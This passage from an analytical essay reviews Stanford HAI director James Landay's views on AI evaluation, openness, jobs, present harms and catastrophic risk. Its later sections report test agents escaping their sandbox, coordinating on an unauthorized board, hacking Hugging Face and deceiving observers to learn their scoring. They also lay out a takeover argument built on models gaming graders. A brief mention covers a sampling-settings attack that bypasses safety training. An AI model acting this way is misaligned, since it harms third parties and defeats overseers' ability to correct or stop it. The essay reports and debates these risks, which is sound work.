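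Zhao and colleagues reply only that companies should "supplement" benchmarks with pilots, field experiments and long-term studies. Ziems and colleagues concede that such evaluations are "often more complex and expensive". Neither publication explains how a company that releases several models a year should choose which ones to test on people.

They describe some compromises. "Centaur" evaluations score a person and a model working together, and specialized benchmarks use tasks from fields like medicine or law. Another language model can also judge the output. Jörke and his coauthors tried this on their simulated conversations, and the automatic judge also rated GPTCoach above plain GPT-4. But it classed 14.5 percent of GPTCoach's behaviors as contrary to the method, compared with 3.5 percent for the human coder. The coding schemes differed somewhat, which may explain part of the gap. This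 kind of judge seems good enough for choosing between two versions of a product, but less reliable for deciding whether either is good enough to release.

Some findings will also still hold when the next model comes out, such as that coaches want to ask questions before they advise. Zhao and colleagues go further and say that the biggest improvements for users often come from a system's design rather than from a better model. The GPTCoach comparison supports this claim for the conversation itself, because the same model behaved very differently once the researchers added their steps. The Bloom trial doesn't test the claim, because it compared an app with a language model to one without.

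Landay's group uses benchmarks too. While developing Bloom, it built a set of 600 examples to test the coach's safety filters. That suggests it is sensible to screen every new version for known dangers with inexpensive tests, and to run studies with people when the product or its use changes substantially.

### From evaluation to openness

A trial can show that a system fails people, but not why. In the May 2026 interview about HAI's merger, Landay told Stanford University that nobody can understand whether AI systems are safe or harmful "if you don't know what's in them". Ziems and colleagues explain that when training data is secret, outsiders can't work out why a model stereotypes some groups and omits others, or why it reveals private information. Nor can they confirm whether benchmark questions were in the data. Landay told McKinsey that a few large corporations control the models, and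 that academics lack the computing power to build models big enough to find out how they work.

He overstates the point, as his own research shows. His group had no access to GPT-4's training data but still measured how the model behaved as a coach, and a randomized trial can reveal that a closed system is harming people. But outsiders can't explain why the harm occurs, and they often can't fix it. Opening the system doesn't guarantee an explanation, because large neural networks are hard to understand even for people who can inspect them.

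In Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), Landay, John Etchemendy, Fei-Fei Li and Chris Manning make a historical case for openness. They argue that AI advanced because researchers shared their methods, software and data, and that companies are now withdrawing from this exchange. They cite Meta's cuts to its research lab, six-month embargoes on papers at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's preference for blog posts and product launches over peer-reviewed publication. They also praise shared benchmarks. This is compatible with Landay's criticism of benchmarks, since a common test can help researchers compare methods even if it doesn't show who benefits.

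The essay doesn't discuss the risks of openness. Ziems and colleagues describe an attack that got past the safety training of 11 open models at little cost, just by changing the settings that control word selection. They also note that some communities, particularly Indigenous groups, don't want AI developers to collect their data.

### HAI's plans after the merger

Landay wants HAI to publish its data, code, models and courses openly. HAI's merger with Stanford Data Science brought it a computing system called Marlowe and expertise in large datasets. He justified the merger partly by the need for "large, often sensitive datasets" in fields like health care. HAI could hardly publish such datasets in full, and he hasn't said where the limits of open data would be.

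He also wants research teams of 20 to 30 people, compared with perhaps five in a traditional university lab. Professional engineers, data scientists, program managers and designers would work alongside faculty and students. In education, HAI will work with the Stanford Accelerator for Learning to study how people learn and how schools assess them, from childhood through adulthood. Its research on society will cover changes in jobs and in how companies organize work, as well as tools for designing with communities and society in mind.

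Landay says HAI must also work with universities outside the West, so that it isn't "just exporting a Silicon Valley worldview". The data used to train language models support his concern. Ziems and colleagues cite one multilingual training set with 2.7 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, which tens of millions of people speak. Landay said some collaborations had begun and others were under discussion in Asia, the Middle East and Europe. He didn't name the partners or say how much influence they would have over the research.

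### Computing power and independence

HAI's own figures on computing power are discouraging. In *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) reported that companies had more than 1,000 times as much computing power as universities and produced models 50 times larger. They wrote that no university in the world could build a system on par with the industry's best. Those figures are two years old, but the October 2025 essay still described universities as short of computing power, data and engineers. Landay calls Marlowe "highly successful" but doesn't say how big it is.

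The funding gap between universities and companies is just as large. In November 2026 Stanford HAI announced grants of $3.5 million for seven research teams, an average of $500,000 each. For a team of 20, that is $25,000 a person before computing costs. The essay cites reports that Meta offered top researchers signing packages of $100 million or more, each enough to fund the whole round of grants more than 28 times, though the grants are only part of HAI's funding. The essay proposes that university centers on several continents share computers, data and staff, but gives no budget.

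Evaluation costs far less than building a leading model. The GPTCoach team used GPT-4 through OpenAI's ordinary paid service and wrote prompts instead of training a model. Stanford can therefore afford to study what AI systems do to the people who use them, which is the work that most clearly follows from Landay's argument. Researchers who work this way still depend on a company that can change or withdraw the model during a study.

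The independence of university research is harder to judge. At Davos, Landay described academia as "neutral ground", in contrast to companies driven by profit. Yet the 2026 report for executives is an initiative of HAI's Corporate Members Program, and its last page invites companies to get in touch. The academic survey by Ziems and colleagues criticizes benchmarks that put efficiency and profitability first, and it includes environmental costs among the effects to evaluate. In the executive report, Zhao and colleagues say that human-centered AI "offers a competitive advantage", but they give no sales or profit figures and leave out environmental costs. The report probably differs more because it was written for executives than because of any pressure from sponsors, and it still criticizes the industry's testing. But a company that followed the report would measure a narrower set of effects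 than the survey recommends.

The October 2025 essay includes industry partners in the network it proposes. Neither the essay nor the merger interview gives the share of HAI's funding that comes from companies. Readers would need to know that share if HAI evaluated a corporate member's product.

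## Generative AI's harms, jobs and the dispute over catastrophic risk

Landay thinks AI is already causing most of the harms he wants companies to look for. He listed these harms after the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. He told Stanford HAI that speakers there had spent less time than before on superhuman or sentient AI, but still not enough time on what he calls the four Ds: deepfakes, disinformation, discrimination and displacement of jobs.

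### The four Ds

Deepfakes are realistic images, videos or recordings of things that never happened, often showing real people. Landay gave an example from just days earlier, when voters in New Hampshire received automated phone calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice. He expected more deepfakes because AI-generated video and audio kept improving.

Landay said that a disinformation campaign, which spreads falsehoods on purpose, once took hundreds of people but now takes two people and AI, and that it might influence voters in a major election year. The reduction in labor is easy to believe, but the influence on voters is harder to establish, because a campaign must also reach people and persuade them, and generating text more easily does neither by itself.

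Discrimination by AI systems predates generative AI. Landay said that systems had treated people differently by race, gender and age, and that developers were not much closer to fixing many of these faults. Yet he also said that the vision software that couldn't recognize Black women was not very hard to fix. Both statements can be true if known faults are easy to fix but others are hard to find, in which case the main need is better testing.

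Landay didn't think AI would eliminate all jobs, but he expected it to displace many workers and said the gains and losses would not "be distributed evenly". He counted displacement among four "real and current" risks, but HAI's list describes it as "potential", which makes it a forecast.

Landay's remedy for all four harms is to design with the wider community and society in mind from the start. It fits discrimination best, since the developer usually doesn't intend the harm and can correct it. Designers can also make their tools harder to misuse, but someone who fakes a phone call to deceive voters intends the harm and can switch to a less carefully designed tool.

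### Tutors and chatbot doctors

Landay is much more hopeful about education. He told McKinsey in December 2024 that, in addition to regular schooling, AI would give people a personal tutor that understands what they find difficult and what motivates them. He expected about five rough years while schools decided what to ban and how to grade, but thought that after ten years people would look back and see that education had improved. His reason is that schools rely heavily on rote learning and on assessments that no longer work well when students have AI. That is a good reason to expect schools to change, but it doesn't show that they will improve.

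His group has tested a small version of such a tutor in China. Foreigners learning Chinese used flash cards that changed with their location, so a learner in a taxi practiced talking to the driver and one in a restaurant practiced ordering food. Landay also asked whether a child's AI should be a teacher, a tutor, a companion, a pet or none of these. Better software won't answer that question, and he wants people to decide it before the technology is ready.

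He has similar hopes for health care. He told India's *Economic Times* that generative AI could improve lives in both fields only if designers remove the harms and governments regulate it, according to Telecom Live's summary of the interview, *Real AI threats are disinformation, bias, and lack of transparency*.

A poll in March 2026 found that a third of adults ask chatbots for health advice. Landay told the *New York Times* that "there are a lot of problems" with the practice, but "there's a reason people are doing this." The article, which The Star ran in Malaysia as *Doctors couldn’t help them. They rolled the dice with AI* (2026), is mostly about women with complex chronic illnesses that doctors had failed to diagnose for years. One of them, Patty Costello, described her symptoms to ChatGPT and got a list of nine possible conditions. An allergist confirmed one, and with medication she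 estimates that she is about 80 percent better.

Landay's comment follows his 2019 rule of looking at people's problems before the technology. Costello had already seen many doctors, so it would be unfair to compare the chatbot with an ideal doctor who had time for her.

Still, her experience isn't typical. The Star also reports a February 2026 study in which people without medical training used chatbots to identify the illness in detailed scenarios and decide what to do next. They were right less than half the time. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health team, objected that the study didn't match how people use chatbots, and the company added that its models had since improved. Better models may help only so much, because the study tested the person and the chatbot together, and a user can leave out an important symptom or believe a wrong suggestion. Many of the newspaper's success stories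 came from people with medical expertise, such as a physical therapist who could reject most of ChatGPT's ideas about her pain.

Landay told McKinsey that models' tendency to make up facts may be "a fundamental problem". If so, a safe medical chatbot would have to make fewer errors and also help users notice the ones it still makes.

### From "large displacement" to changed jobs

There is little public record of Landay's views on work after Davos. In July 2025 he spoke to the *San Francisco Examiner* for an article headlined "Why AI Is Likely To Change Jobs Rather Than Kill Them". According to Stanford HAI's summary, he spoke about AI's effects on the workforce. In May 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to study how AI is reshaping work, according to Axios (2026). That month Landay appeared in another *Examiner* article, about state policymakers' disagreements over job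 losses. HAI's summary mentions only that he discussed how earlier technologies had affected productivity growth.

These headlines are more reassuring than his warning at Davos, but they don't show that he changed his mind. Newspapers write their own headlines, and even the one from 2025 is compatible with what he said in 2024. If AI takes over half of an accountant's tasks, her firm may change her job, or it may dismiss her and hire someone else for the remaining work, in which case she loses her job even though the number of jobs stays the same. The history of productivity doesn't settle the question either, since a technology can make a country richer while some of its workers never recover their old wages.

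Landay has consistently favored AI that augments people. Stanford HAI's *About* page quotes him, as director, saying that human-centered AI is about "augmenting rather than replacing humans". At Davos he advised companies to let employees experiment with generative AI, because employees would find the best uses for it. He also told companies still trying to get it right not to worry about being left behind.

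Following this advice about what to build wouldn't necessarily protect jobs. If an AI assistant lets each of ten insurance clerks process 25 percent more claims, eight clerks can do the work of ten. Whether the other two keep their jobs depends on whether the insurer has more claims or other work for them, which the assistant's designer doesn't control.

Economists have so far found little sign of large job losses. Erika McEntarfer, a labor economist and former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, says in HSJ Chronicle's *A reality check on the AI jobs hysteria* that AI's impact on the labor market is "likely small right now". In *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence*, the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, also finds no evidence of widespread job losses, but it says younger workers entering some professions do face real pressure. Landay's prediction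 of uneven losses therefore looks better supported than his prediction of large ones.

It is too early to call the larger prediction wrong. McEntarfer herself says innovations take time to spread through industries and occupations. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, said at HAI's fall conference in November 2026 that he had never seen "such a gap between the capabilities and what's actually on the ground", according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Future Is Still a Choice*. If companies have barely begun to use what AI can do, today's employment figures are weak evidence of what will happen to jobs when companies use more of it.

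### Why he objects to "doomerism"

Landay makes two arguments against focusing on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The first is about what AI can do now or will soon be able to do. The second is about what deserves attention now, and it could be right even if the first is wrong.

Landay told the *Economic Times* that he isn't worried about superhuman intelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. His "biggest prediction" in December 2025 was that there would be no AGI in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will Happen in 2026*. The prediction is hard to check because experts disagree about what would count as AGI. It also covers only one year, so someone could accept it and still fear AGI in later years.

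A 2024 *Examiner* interview with Landay concerns a more specific danger, nuclear war. Stanford HAI lists it under the headline *Why This Stanford Expert Isn’t Worried About AI Starting A Nuclear War* but doesn't include his reasons. To dismiss that risk, he would need an argument about how armed forces use AI and who makes the final decision. Doubts about superintelligence wouldn't be enough, because a fairly simple system could contribute to a nuclear war by giving officers a false warning of an attack.

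The argument about attention is stronger. At Davos, Landay complained that present risks got too little of the discussion. Terry Winograd, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, develops the reasoning in his talk *What's up with AI*, arguing that speculation about AI as savior or apocalypse "diverts our attention" from existing problems such as surveillance, unequal incomes and the loss of trust in institutions (Winograd, 2025). Legislators and journalists do have limited time. Present harms, such as a fake phone call to a voter, are also more definite than those of a superintelligence, which nobody can describe exactly.

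But neither man shows that worrying about future risks takes effort away from present ones. Some measures, such as independent testing, may reduce both. Landay also listed job displacement as a harm while it was still mostly a forecast, so he can't dismiss other risks just because they are forecasts. He would need to argue that losing control of AI is much less likely than job losses, or that people can do less about it now.

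On 16 September 2026 the *Examiner* published another interview with Landay, headlined "Stanford AI Expert Calls For More Transparency, Less Doomerism". "Doomerism" is a dismissive name for the belief that AI will probably end in catastrophe. According to Stanford HAI, Landay was responding to the "latest round" of doomerism and discussing what policymakers should do about it. Two months earlier, an incident at OpenAI had given people who hold this belief some of their best evidence.

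### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation would score them.

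Six days after Landay's interview appeared, three of his colleagues discussed the case in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* Diyi Yang, who wrote the 2026 reports on language models with him, said researchers already knew that models exploit shortcuts to meet an objective, but she found the scale and complexity of the coordination new. Surya Ganguli, an applied physicist, said that interacting models can develop "whole new emergent properties" that a single model lacks, and that the science of such groups is only beginning. This is a problem for the evaluations Landay favors, which mostly study people using one system, because an agent that behaves well with one user may behave differently among hundreds of other agents.

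Rob Reich, a political scientist and associate director of HAI, was more troubled by what appeared to be deliberate deception than by the agents' coordination. The agents seemed to recognize that people might detect them, and they took steps to mislead those people. "I think we have genuine cause for concern," Reich said. In an interview for *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group* (Pinney, 2026), he said that people are "no longer in the realm of the hypothetical" about potentially dangerous AI.

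Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, gave a much starker warning in Toronto in November 2026, when he said he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (*'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). The worry is that models trained to get high scores are learning to game the grading instead of helping people.

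The case for expecting a takeover builds on this. If a model can sometimes score well by fooling the grader, training will reinforce the deception along with the useful behavior. More capable models will deceive in ways that are harder to catch, while their high scores lead companies to give them more work and more access to computers. Eventually, even for a model with no hostility toward people, the most reliable way to keep its score high may be to control the grading, and therefore the people who could correct it or switch it off.

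The first part of this argument is close to Landay's complaint about benchmarks. Christiano adds that the system itself may learn to pursue the score at people's expense. The agents that broke into another company's computers, apparently to find out how they would be scored, look like an example of what both men describe.

The rest of the argument challenges Landay's method of learning by trying a design on people and revising it. That method works if people survive the mistakes and keep control of the system. After a takeover, nobody could revise anything, so it could make sense to spend heavily on preventing one even if it is unlikely. Landay's own rule about forecasting harm to society does not exclude this kind of harm.

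The break-in makes the danger harder to dismiss as speculation, because hundreds of agents coordinated, deceived people and harmed an outsider. It doesn't confirm Christiano's three-year figure, since the agents had a narrow aim and attacking one company is far easier than taking control from governments and armies. But the agents didn't have to be AGI to carry out the break-in, so even if Landay is right about AGI in 2026, he could be wrong to feel reassured.

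### Rules for testing, release and harm

Landay has long accepted that AI needs regulation. At Davos he heard many people praise efforts to limit AI, and he thought the difficulty was writing rules that wouldn't go out of date each time it advanced. In Stanford HAI's *Predictions for AI in 2025*, he expected the Trump administration to roll back some of President Biden's AI guidelines, leaving regulation to the European Union and a patchwork of American states. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and California has since become an important regulator.

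Landay's position on SB 1047, California's best-known AI bill, is less clear. According to a California State Senate press release, if a model cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required its developer to test whether it could cause critical harm and to add safeguards. The *Examiner* included Landay's comments in a July 2024 article headlined "Wiener's Bill To Avert Catastrophic AI Harms Draws Plenty Of Fire", but HAI's summary doesn't indicate whether he criticized the bill. The governor vetoed SB 1047, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. California later adopted SB 53, which requires AI companies to be more transparent and is closer to what Landay called for in September 2026.

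The July incident exposed a gap in rules that apply only when a company releases a product. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the harm occurred during development and testing, before the public had access to the models. They also mention attacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. They want the law to cover how companies run experiments. A duty to test before release, like the one in SB 1047, would not be enough if the test itself is unsafe.

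Landay also supports making companies pay for harm. This may persuade them to secure their tests to prevent another break-in, because Hugging Face can sue. But it can't do much about a disaster so large that no company could pay for it, or one that leaves no working court, so the rules for those cases have to take effect before any harm occurs.

Landay's ideas could cover some of this. His argument for including ethicists from the start of a project also applies to the people who secure a test environment before anyone runs an agent in it.

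Both sides also want more transparency and better evaluation. Reich told Pinney that an escape-proof test environment would be only a "band-aid", and that better ways of measuring AI would do more. He now advises Newsom on an executive order issued the same week as Landay's interview. The order sets up independent oversight of AI companies and work on an emergency shut-off for the most advanced models. Landay's preference for outside evaluation over company promises fits well with independent oversight.

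But they may not mean the same thing by transparency. Landay usually means knowing what goes into a model, especially its training data. That knowledge wouldn't have revealed the agents' message board, which investigators could find only by examining what the agents did inside OpenAI. Preventing another such incident would require companies to open their test records and report their failures, including those involving models they never release.

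The September interview is the only item on catastrophic risk that HAI lists for Landay since the break-in. HAI summarizes it without mentioning the agents or saying what he wants companies to disclose.
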